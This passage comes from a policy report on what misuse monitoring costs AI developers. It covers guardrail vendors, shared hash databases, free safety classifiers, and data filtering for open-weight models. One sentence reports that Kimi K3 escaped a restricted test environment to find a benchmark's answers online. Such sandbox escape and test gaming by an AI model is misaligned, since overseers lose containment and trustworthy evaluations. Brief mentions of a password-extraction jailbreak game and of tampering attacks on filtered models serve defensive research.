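Local knowledge is scarce even for wealthy buyers. NYU Stern's *Who Moderates The Social Media Giants?* links Facebook's outsourcing of moderation to inadequate review of hate speech in developing countries. Facebook could afford any vendor, but its size gave it no advantage here. A small company with staff from the affected country might do better there.

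Automated tools are also less reliable in some languages than in others. Perspective, a Google service, scores comments for toxicity from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the service gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A site that hid every comment above 0.7 would have hidden the English insult but shown the Hindi one, and its owner would have had to employ someone who reads Hindi to discover this.

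### Filters and tests for companies that use AI

Moderation vendors and newer security firms now sell similar services to AI developers and to businesses that build products on other companies' models. Their filters, often called guardrails, screen requests and answers like the large developers' own classifiers, but they apply the customer's rules. Vendors also attack a customer's product before launch to find its weak points, and monitor its logs afterwards. Alice sells all of these services, and Hive's classifiers can check images generated by a model as easily as images from users.

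New vendors have found ways around the shortage of attack data. Lakera, a Swiss start-up without a large chatbot of its own, ran a public game called Gandalf in which players tried to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. Every attempt gave the company another example of an attack. Players who want a password behave differently from criminals who want malware, so the game is only a partial substitute for data on real misuse.

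Large security companies have bought many of these firms. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera. Unlike Twitter, which bought Smyte, these buyers are mainly in the business of selling security to other companies, so small developers can still get the products. However, a company that sells mainly to banks and governments may give little attention to a customer with twenty employees.

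A guardrail can block a suspicious request but does not by itself investigate the account behind it, so it covers only part of misuse monitoring. The vendor may also need access to private conversations. The trust-and-safety leaders DSIT's researchers interviewed worried about this access because a breach at the vendor could expose their users.

Platforms can also get locked in to a moderation vendor, as small banks do with their core software. Shulruff and colleagues warn that a platform's appeals, reports and staff routines come to depend on the vendor's tools. A few vendors could end up deciding how most of an industry does its oversight. Small firms would gain oversight capacity, but the vendors would be protected from competition.

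### The closure of Perspective

Perspective, which Google's Jigsaw unit has offered free since 2017, will close on 31 December 2026. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the *New York Times* and Vox Media used it. It worked in 18 languages, and a small forum could connect to it without training a model. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to falling demand for a standalone tool and Jigsaw's new priorities, and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

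Even while the service was running, users had less control than they may have realised. Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions or publishing a full list of changes. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Moderation on a website with a fixed cut-off could have become much more lenient without any change to the site's settings. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public safety benchmark.

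Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and argue that researchers should own the tools they measure with. They have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that people can compare future tools with it. They also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions for labelling their training data. They acknowledge that they could criticise Perspective partly because it is relatively open. Jigsaw published some of its own evidence of bias, while most commercial competitors reveal too little for outsiders to find the same faults.

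Some Perspective users have an easy replacement. Discourse, which makes forum software, has been contacting affected customers, and its support forum recommends general-purpose AI models instead. When one forum owner there complained that Gemini Flash 2.0 was not good enough for his community, he was told that newer versions had since come out. A general-purpose model can follow a site's own rules, which Perspective could not, but the site may have to pay for each comment the model checks.

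OpenAI's moderation service is free, but Hartmann and colleagues think it would recreate the old dependence. It uses a fixed list of thirteen categories, and customers who ask for the latest version may get a different model without noticing. A small AI developer using the service would also be sending the text it wants checked to a competitor. Open-weight safety models avoid this, since the developer can keep a copy and run it for as long as it likes.

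A developer that rents its filter can keep a few thousand of its own conversations with labels that its staff have checked. It can run these through the filter every month to detect unannounced changes, and test any replacement on them before switching. At five minutes each, labelling 3,000 conversations would take one person about six weeks. A company with twenty employees can afford that, but the person has to know the product and its users well enough to label the conversations correctly.

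## Shared databases of illegal content and free safety tools

Platforms can reduce monitoring costs by sharing lists of material already identified as illegal. The first lists covered images of child sexual abuse, and later ones added terrorist propaganda and suspected offenders' accounts. Some AI developers have joined these schemes, and since 2023 a few have released safety classifiers that anyone can download for free.

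### How hash matching works

Hash matching resembles the song recognition that YouTube and Audible Magic use. After an analyst confirms that an image is illegal, software turns it into a hash, a string of numbers that identifies the image. The hash goes on a shared list. When a user uploads a picture to another platform, that platform computes the picture's hash and compares it with the list. If it finds a match, it can block the upload and report the user. The platform doesn't need a copy of the original image, which would usually be illegal to keep.

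An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. Microsoft says offenders used to avoid detection by resizing pictures or adding a small mark. In 2009 it began working with Dartmouth College on PhotoDNA, which recognises slightly altered copies. Software of this kind removes the colour, shrinks the image to a standard size, divides it into a grid and records as numbers how the brightness changes within each square. A small mark affects only a few of those numbers, so a platform can treat two hashes as a match if they are close enough. Microsoft offers its *PhotoDNA Cloud Service* free to organisations it approves.

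Companies can pool hashes only if their software produces the same kind, and video hashes come in several incompatible kinds. An industry project has hashed more than 784,000 known abuse videos so that platforms with different systems can look for them, according to the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*. The Tech Coalition is an alliance of 60 technology companies that work against child sexual exploitation.

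### The lists and the price of joining

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, keeps one of the main lists of abuse images. Its analysts review each image or video at least three times before adding its hash. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains that US law requires companies to report abuse they become aware of, but that using the list is voluntary.

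Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its members share a database of hashes of terrorist images, videos and documents, and alert each other when an attacker broadcasts violence online. GIFCT (2025) describes the database as it stood at the end of 2024. The Tech Coalition runs a third system, Lantern, for sharing information about offenders as well as files (*Lantern transparency report 2025*).

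| | NCMEC's hash list | GIFCT's database | Lantern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | NCMEC's reporting service opened in 1998 | 2017 | 2023 |
| Size | 12.1 million hashes | 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items | 983,602 pieces of information shared in 2025 |
| Companies | 78 with access | 33 members, 24 of them using the database or connecting to it | 31 enrolled |
| What joining takes | Voluntary sign-up | Published policies and regular reports; a voluntary contribution | An application, a legal agreement, and yearly training and review |

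GIFCT's review *2025* (2025) reports that membership had grown to nearly 40 by December 2025, with Anthropic among the new members. Cost is unlikely to keep a small company out, because GIFCT suggests a contribution based on revenue but lets ordinary members decide what to pay. In 2024, GIFCT spent about $184,000 on the database and its emergency alerts, or roughly $5,600 per member. These figures exclude general overheads and the time members' staff spend finding and labelling material.

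The other conditions take more work. A member has to regularly publish data on its moderation, handle users' reports and appeals, commit publicly to respecting human rights, and support civil society groups that oppose extremism. A company with twenty employees might spend more on the reports than on its contribution. GIFCT now advises applicants on meeting these conditions, which also helps spread these practices.

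### Who reports to the US centre

The work of detection is still spread unevenly among companies, despite free tools. NCMEC received about 21.2 million reports from companies in 2025. Five companies sent more than 75% of them, an average of over three million each, while about 300 others sent the rest, an average of fewer than 18,000 each. More than 2,000 companies had registered to report, so around 85% of them sent no reports.

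Much of this gap comes from differences in size, and some of the companies that reported nothing may have had nothing to report. Access to NCMEC's list is a better indicator, and 78 companies had it, less than 4% of those registered. But this understates how many use hash matching, because companies can get hashes elsewhere. Of the 57 Tech Coalition members that answered its survey for 2025, 37 used PhotoDNA and 22 used hashes or keywords from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity with its own list.

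Matching a file is also easier than writing a report that police can use. At 12 companies that each sent at least 100 reports, more than half of the reports lacked the information needed to locate the offence. Four of the 12 were AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI. Amazon's unit sent more than 1.1 million reports about suspected abuse images in training data, with no usable information about an offender or victim. NCMEC saw significant improvement from Amazon's unit and xAI in early 2026.

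Amazon could afford to hire people to write better reports. The Washington Times (2026) reported that eight companies accounted for 17 million reports, and that some companies struggled with the content of their reports while others seemed largely indifferent. A small developer with one conscientious employee will send far fewer reports than a large company, but its reports may therefore be more useful.

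Bradley (2025), in *Addressing Illegal Harms on Small and Emerging Platforms*, finds that many small platforms respond weakly because they lack the capacity or, less often, the willingness. Some present themselves as defenders of free speech and oppose regulation on principle, so a cheaper tool would not persuade them. Bradley drew on meetings with regulators, police and researchers rather than a survey of small platforms, so the size of each group is unclear. Small platforms are numerous, however. The British regulator Ofcom expected the country's online safety law to cover more than 100,000 services, about 2,500 for every member of GIFCT.

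Joining a shared system seems to solve only part of the problem. After a gunman attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022, a copy of his video on Streamable, a small video site, received more than three million views. Streamable joined GIFCT in 2024, which gave it access to the hashes and alerts. Yet in 2025 it was one of the 12 companies whose reports to NCMEC mostly lacked a location.

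Some organisations have made joining easier. The IWF built Image Intercept, a service that lets smaller companies and start-ups use its hash list to comply with British law, according to its *Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts* (2025). The Tech Coalition's free Pathways programme gives non-members guidance and help with tools. Six participants, including the image-model developer Stability AI, became full members in 2025.

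Legal permission matters as much as price. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* records that the temporary EU measure allowing platforms to search voluntarily for abuse images expired on 3 April 2026. During an earlier gap that began in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58%. Companies still had their software and lists but had less legal freedom to use them.

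### Lantern and accounts that move between platforms

Hashes can identify known files, but they can't identify a person who moves to another site after a ban. Through Lantern, companies can share "signals", which include web addresses, usernames and keywords as well as hashes. In one case, Meta investigated a man suspected of selling abuse images and shared what it found. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, then found and closed 18 connected accounts, and Microsoft took action against several Xbox accounts. Block would have struggled to recognise the payments without Meta's information, much as a single Dutch bank saw only ordinary bills in a laundering chain.

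Companies acted against about 31,500 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern, down from 102,082 in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The number of web addresses they acted against fell from 135,077 to 27,646, while the number of images, videos and other items they removed rose from 7,048 to 17,778. These totals cover only what companies chose to report, and companies are still changing how they count, so the declines don't prove Lantern became less useful. But the Tech Coalition acknowledges that members shared less account information and that some signals were out of date. Only 6,941 of the 983,602 signals in 2025, or 0.7%, contained account information.

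Lantern requires a lot of work from its members' staff. A member has to investigate each signal and find a breach of its own rules before it acts. Only five companies connected their systems to Lantern directly, while 22 relied on its user interface and four had not finished getting access. Fifteen companies contributed signals, up from eight a year earlier. Meta hosts the system for free, which keeps it cheap but leaves the other members dependent on one large company.

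Lantern is open to any company that passes its checks, whereas the Frontier Model Forum shares threat information among a few large AI developers. So far, Lantern has carried little that AI developers could use. In 2025, companies shared 5,641 signals about AI-generated or AI-altered abuse material, all of them web addresses from social media companies. Most led to services that make fake nude pictures. The Tech Coalition planned a separate group for AI companies in 2026.

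### Douek's objection

A shared list also spreads the opinions of whoever adds to it. In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2020) uses the term "content cartels" for arrangements in which platforms jointly remove content or people "without adequate oversight". Douek accepts that cooperation works well against child abuse images, because the harm is extreme and nearly everyone agrees on what counts, but objects to extending the same method to material that people disagree about.

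Technology executives shared this concern in 2016. They hesitated to build a terrorism database because definitions of terrorism vary and some governments call their critics terrorists. After attacks in Paris and Brussels, EU legislators threatened new laws, and by the end of the year the companies had announced the database. Others have since proposed similar systems for foreign propaganda, faked videos and hate speech. Even a narrow list can go wrong, as it did in 2008 when the IWF listed the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions. British internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most people in Britain temporarily could not edit any page on the site.

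Douek points out that the companies could have competed to build the best removal technology instead of sharing it. In Sutton's terms, their spending would have been an endogenous sunk cost, and the largest companies would probably have won. Sharing spares small platforms that expense but also makes it harder for them to offer an alternative. In his Jotwell review, James Grimmelmann summarises the other dangers Douek identifies: outsiders cannot tell who made a decision, the shared process makes the decision look more legitimate than it is, and speakers removed from one platform have fewer places left to go.

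GIFCT's own figures give this argument some support. About 91% of its hashes have a label for the type of behaviour, and about three-quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorism, while only 2% are for imminent threats. It can be difficult to decide whether a video glorifies an attack or documents it, yet members had left feedback on only about 2% of the hashes. Nearly all of that feedback agreed with the original label, which is mildly reassuring, but members probably didn't choose which hashes to check at random.

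GIFCT's main reply is that a hash doesn't automatically remove content, because each member decides under its own rules what to do about a match. This protects users best on platforms with enough staff to review matches. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) warns that smaller platforms have less capacity to review the material behind shared signals. These platforms may simply accept a larger company's judgement. One participant in the discussion it describes thought that not using these systems would probably create larger human rights risks than using them, especially for children.

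GIFCT has changed its governance since Douek wrote. It became an independent organisation in 2020. A human rights assessment it commissioned, published in 2021, recommended adding board members beyond the four founders. Members did not do so until late 2025, when they elected Discord and Twitch to the board for 2026, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Twitch belongs to Amazon, so the election gave small companies less representation than it might seem. People from governments and civil society sit on a separate committee that can only advise. The Global Network Initiative still wants users to have a way to challenge wrongful removals and get the entry in the shared database corrected.

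### Why matching fails on new material

Hash lists work because offenders share the same files repeatedly. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared in its reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

An AI model can produce a new image or passage of text for every request, and no list can contain its hash in advance. If someone uses AI to alter a photograph of a real victim, the result may also differ too much from the original for PhotoDNA to recognise it. Once an analyst has found and hashed a generated image, other platforms can block copies, but this does little for the developer, whose model will produce a different image next time.

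AI developers can still use hash matching on files from elsewhere, such as training data and pictures that customers upload, but they need classifiers for new material. The number of Tech Coalition members with image classifiers rose from 13 in 2022 to 41 in 2025. Classifiers take much more work to create than hashes. To detect adults grooming children in Korean-language conversations, one project had to label more than four million lines of text from 50,000 conversations, and the resulting model was still in testing.

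### ROOST and free classifiers

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that develops free safety software. It launched in February 2025 with $27 million for its first four years. Its backers included OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox, along with philanthropic foundations. The budget averages $6.75 million a year, less than a quarter of what the developer in the earlier hypothetical example spends on its core team, software and lawyers.

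ROOST's software handles some of the work after a classifier flags something. Osprey, which Discord built for itself, lets staff write rules that catch suspicious patterns, such as twenty new accounts posting the same link within a minute. The social network Bluesky has adopted it. Another tool, Coop, gives human reviewers a place to work through cases. Both are alternatives to paid moderation software.

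OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models, in October 2025 and worked with ROOST to test them. A developer writes a policy in ordinary language and gives it to the model along with a message or conversation. The model decides whether the content breaks the policy and explains its reasoning. A game company can allow talk of killing monsters while banning threats against players, and can change the rule without training anything. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that its models may be too slow and expensive to check everything.

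Meta's Llama Guard, first released in December 2023, is closer to a conventional classifier. Meta trained it to sort prompts and responses into set categories of harm, and a later version also checks images. A developer that uses these categories unchanged adopts Meta's view of what is harmful, which brings back some of Douek's problem. A developer that writes its own policy for gpt-oss-safeguard has more control, though OpenAI's training still influences how the model interprets that policy.

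A small developer could use Llama Guard to scan every conversation and gpt-oss-safeguard to reread the ones Llama Guard flags. With the invented figures used earlier, gpt-oss-safeguard would read about 10,000 of ten million conversations a month. Its smaller version runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. If a card rents for $2 an hour, a year's rental costs about $17,500, or 0.035% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 million a year. Scanning all ten million conversations with Llama Guard would cost more, but probably far less than the $1 million a year that the invented vendor charges for a full service.

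The vendor's price also covers work that the free models don't do. With the free models, the developer's own staff have to write the policy, label examples from its product to measure the models' mistakes, and investigate flagged accounts. They also have to keep the system up to date, since attackers can download the same models and practise against them in private. As at the American banks, staff time may well cost more than the software.

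Testing whether an image model will produce child abuse material can create illegal images, even when the purpose is to prevent them. Tech Coalition members have written a template for reporting such images to NCMEC so that police don't mistake the tester for an offender. A small company can copy the template, but it also needs a lawyer to tell it which tests it may run.

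## Open-weight developers

A free classifier helps only a company that can see its users' conversations. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see what people do with their copies. It also can't ban users it doesn't know about or recall the model once others have downloaded it.

### Who can still monitor

Open-weight developers often also sell online access to their models, and they can monitor those customers as OpenAI does. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and online service on 23 October 2026. It published the weights on 4 November, which let anyone run the model elsewhere.

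| Where the model runs | Who can see the requests | What they can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | Block requests, ban accounts, report crimes |
| A hosting company's service | The host | The same, but only for its own customers |
| A business's own servers | The business | Control what its staff and customers do |
| A private computer | Only the user | Nothing, if the user is the problem |

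Hosting companies matter most for the largest models, since a model small enough to fit on a laptop needs no host. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Storing them at one byte each would take at least ten AI chips with 288 gigabytes of memory apiece. Few people own such equipment, so most users will rent the model from a host.

A host could run the free classifiers on everything it serves, and one system would cover many developers' models. But hosts have less reason than OpenAI to be strict. Two hosts that offer K3.1 Pro sell the same product, so if one blocks a customer's harmless request, the customer can easily move to the other, and so can a criminal who gets blocked. Hosts could reduce this problem by sharing information about banned accounts, as Lantern's members do. Cloud companies that rent out bare machines would be harder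 to include, because their customers install the model themselves and the company doesn't normally see the requests.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

A developer that can't monitor how its model is used can try to make the model less dangerous before releasing it. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and someone who has the weights can recover it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would remain ignorant of dangerous biology if it was never trained on the subject.

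The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on the full data and the others on filtered versions. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. The filter first searched every document for words on a blocklist, which an existing AI model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the documents passed without further checks. The rest went through a small classifier that determined which to remove, so a harmless article that mentioned pathogens could stay. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught.

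The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computing power as training. A filtering run lasted about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost roughly $8,600 if each chip rented for $3 an hour. Training on a document takes more computing power for a larger model, but filtering it doesn't, so for a model ten times as large trained on the same data, the classifier's share would fall to about 0.08%. Large developers therefore have an advantage here too, but filtering costs so little that the advantage hardly matters.

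Building the filter took more skill than running it. O'Brien and colleagues trained the classifier on 198,184 documents, some of which experts had labelled. They published their code and models, so another developer can start from their biology filter, but would need its own experts to build one for another subject, such as chemical weapons.

The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They also withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information supplied during a conversation, for instance through a search tool. The researchers also deliberately kept the models weak, training them only until they could answer half the questions on a four-choice biology test, so the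 results may not carry over to a model as capable as K3.1 Pro.

Later work has tried more precise methods, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting the computing power to a thirtieth. Both methods worked better as models grew. Rathi works at Anthropic, a frontier developer whose open-weight competitors can use the published technique.

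Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. After every fifty ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At one billion parameters, the resulting model needed over 20 times as much retraining to recover its medical knowledge as a model trained with filtering alone. That was still only about two million tokens, or 0.01% of the text in its original training. Suppression adds only about 2% to the number of training steps, but a determined attacker could probably still do the retraining needed to overcome it.

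Researchers also disagree about how much filtering protects against such an attacker. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examined the models from *Deep Ignorance* and concluded that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering. If so, filtering would be useful mainly against people who use the model without modifying it.

Developers of biological models already rely on filtering training data. The DNA model Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the protein model ESM3-open was trained without many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) observes that nobody had tested how well this safeguard resists tampering in such models.

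### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had attracted scrutiny in August after it escaped a restricted test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online.

On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, K3. The cuts doubled the failure rate but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

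One reason may be that Moonshot made the cuts late. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer improves a model already trained on a vast amount of text. Cuts at that stage would leave in place whatever K3 already knew, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A coding assistant has to learn programming, whereas few of its customers would miss virus genomes.

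The British government's AISI tested the released model on three new simulated networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well as an Anthropic model from June, though neither completed the hardest network. No open-weight model had reached this level before. AISI had estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier at cyberattacks, and it considers that gap broadly unchanged. The cuts gave defenders little extra time, if any.

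Moonshot's restraint may also have put it at a competitive disadvantage. By Moonshot's own count, V4.1-Flash, from its rival DeepSeek, solved 85.7% of the tasks, so a security company that wanted an open-weight model to test its clients' defences had a reason to choose DeepSeek. Attackers had the same reason, which limits what one developer can achieve by filtering alone.

### Testing, licences and Chinese law

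Moonshot launched K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Such a delay gives outsiders time to test a model while the developer can still withhold the weights. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed K3 together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading US models 28.5, according to TechInformed. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies without further help once someone had directed it and given it initial access.

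K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot published the weights as promised. Government testing can save a developer money, but it protects the public only if the developer is willing to delay or cancel a release.

Licences do more to bring in revenue than to prevent misuse. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. K3 came with more restrictions, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, and K3.1 Pro has a licence of its own. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China. A developer can also ban fraud in its licence, but fraudsters will ignore the ban and the developer has no way to notice.

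Chinese law requires monitoring, but mainly of services inside China. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the Chinese public. If a company discovers that a user is breaking the law, it must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records and inform the authorities. Companies must also block content that the state prohibits. These duties cover Moonshot's service for Chinese customers but not an American company that hosts Moonshot's model or a copy on someone's computer in Brazil.

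Tests of an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, fit this division. CAISI found it highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. *Position* (2026) warns that political censorship and safety filtering can use the same tools, because whoever selects the training data can remove any subject, including ones the public has good reason to know about.

### How far behind the models are, and who uses them

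Customers will tolerate a lack of oversight more readily if the model is good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights were released, and it grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

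Other estimates of the gap are somewhat larger. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to tests they have seen, so a buyer with unusual work may find an open-weight model less capable than its public scores suggest.

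American companies use these models widely anyway. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site over a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the House report. The report attributes their popularity to low cost, freedom to customise, and performance close to the frontier. It is also a political document in which two Republican chairmen argue for restrictions on Chinese AI. Its account of three companies is more reliable than its predictions because that account draws on the companies' records and answers.

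Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. They power an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and they summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a Moonshot model. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take six months, but that it could move most other uses to different models almost immediately.

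A customer like Airbnb loses very little when the developer doesn't monitor how its model is used. Airbnb can monitor its own assistant, and letting Alibaba do so would mean sharing guests' messages with another company. Misuse monitoring mainly protects people outside the transaction, such as scam victims, so buyers have little reason to pay for it.

Popularity has not necessarily made the developers money, though. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The House report finds that leading Chinese developers are running at heavy losses. These losses are only weak evidence that customers are punishing poor oversight, because a company that gives away its main product would struggle to profit from it even with excellent monitoring.

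Governments could still penalize these developers for security risks. The House report recommends barring Chinese models from federal systems, from work on federal contracts and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Because such a ban would depend on where a model came from, it would exclude a Chinese developer that filtered its data carefully and admit an American one that did no filtering. Earlier in 2026, Washington debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

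### Why open-weight models are cheaper

*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (Provos, 2026) compared list prices for GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July. The table adds K3's launch price from the same month and shows the cost of a job with three million input tokens and one million output tokens.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
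|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $8.60 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | $3 | $15 | $24 |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | $10 | $50 | $80 |

Oversight can explain only a small part of the $71.40 gap between the lowest and highest prices. In the earlier invented example, a developer with $500 million in revenue spent 6.5% of it on oversight, more than ten times the share assumed for the largest developer. If Anthropic spent 6.5%, cutting oversight entirely would take $5.20 off the $80 job, or about 7% of the gap. Even if oversight took a third of Anthropic's revenue, it would account for less than two-fifths of the gap.

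Much of the remaining gap reflects quality, since GLM-5.2 is a weaker model than Fable 5. Comparisons between closer rivals show smaller discounts. Mozilla found that one open-weight model scored two points below Fable 5 on a common index at 30% of the price. It also found that the best open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader at 60% of the price. Oversight costing 6.5% of revenue could explain about a sixth of that 40% discount, enough to affect a close decision between two suppliers.

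Serving costs also differ. K3 uses an estimated 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, so it needs far less computation than its size suggests. Closed developers seldom publish such figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the price difference this explains. Competition also holds down the price of open-weight models. Any company with enough chips can sell access to GLM-5.2, so a host that charged $50 for a million tokens would soon lose its customers. Anthropic, by contrast, sets the price of Fable 5.

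Chinese developers also get help with their costs. The House report describes state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. It also cites a US government assessment that six leading Chinese developers trained on the output of American models on an industrial scale, which would have saved them research. Prices at American hosts could help separate the effects of this help from those of efficient serving. A host in Texas gets no Chinese subsidy for its electricity and chips, so if it can profitably match Z.ai's price, efficient serving must explain much of the discount. Its price would still exclude the cost of training, since it gets the weights free.

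### Control for buyers and costs for others

Provos wants companies to keep the right to run models they can "pin, inspect, and control". Pinning means staying on one version, which would have protected websites from the unannounced changes to Perspective. A company that runs its own copy can also keep its data private and, as Hugging Face did after the July breach, continue working when a supplier refuses a request. Some uses are possible only without monitoring by a supplier. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal.

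Buyers can't inspect everything, however. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included enough detail about the training data to meet the standard definition of open-source AI. A buyer can test K3.1 Pro for hacking skill but can't check what Moonshot removed. Buyers of products built on these models may know even less. The public learned that Composer 2 was built on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified the model.

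Open release also lets a developer shift costs to other people. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The same month, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report that found Z.ai's GLM 5.3 could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser after the fixes became public but before users had received them. As a result, software companies have to release updates faster, and the model's developer doesn't pay for that work.

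Monitoring would not have prevented all of this harm, because criminals also get past the safeguards on closed models, and an attacker who lost access to one open-weight model could download another. But a developer saves the same amount by going without monitoring, however much harm it would have prevented. In the invented example, a developer with $500 million in revenue saves $10 million a year by not renting a monitoring service, even if the service would have prevented far more than $10 million of damage.

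If hosts had to monitor their customers, their prices would include some of that cost. At the hypothetical vendor's rate of 2% of revenue, the $8.60 job would cost about $8.78. The host would still charge far less than Anthropic, but the requirement would not apply to anyone who runs the model on their own machines.

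## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anyone with enough chips can test an open-weight model, but testing a closed model thoroughly requires its developer's cooperation. Learning how the developer trains and supervises the model requires even more cooperation. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some outsiders do this work inside the two companies.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. An embedded evaluator does this work inside the developer, with almost as much access as an employee. A small developer could gain a lot by bringing in a skilled team for a few weeks instead of employing one. But skilled teams are scarce, and they may spend nearly all their time at the largest companies.

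### From release tests to embedded work

Early outside evaluators tested finished models shortly before release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the government institutes now called CAISI and the AI Security Institute, did this with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each ran its own tests of the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and of how well its safeguards worked.

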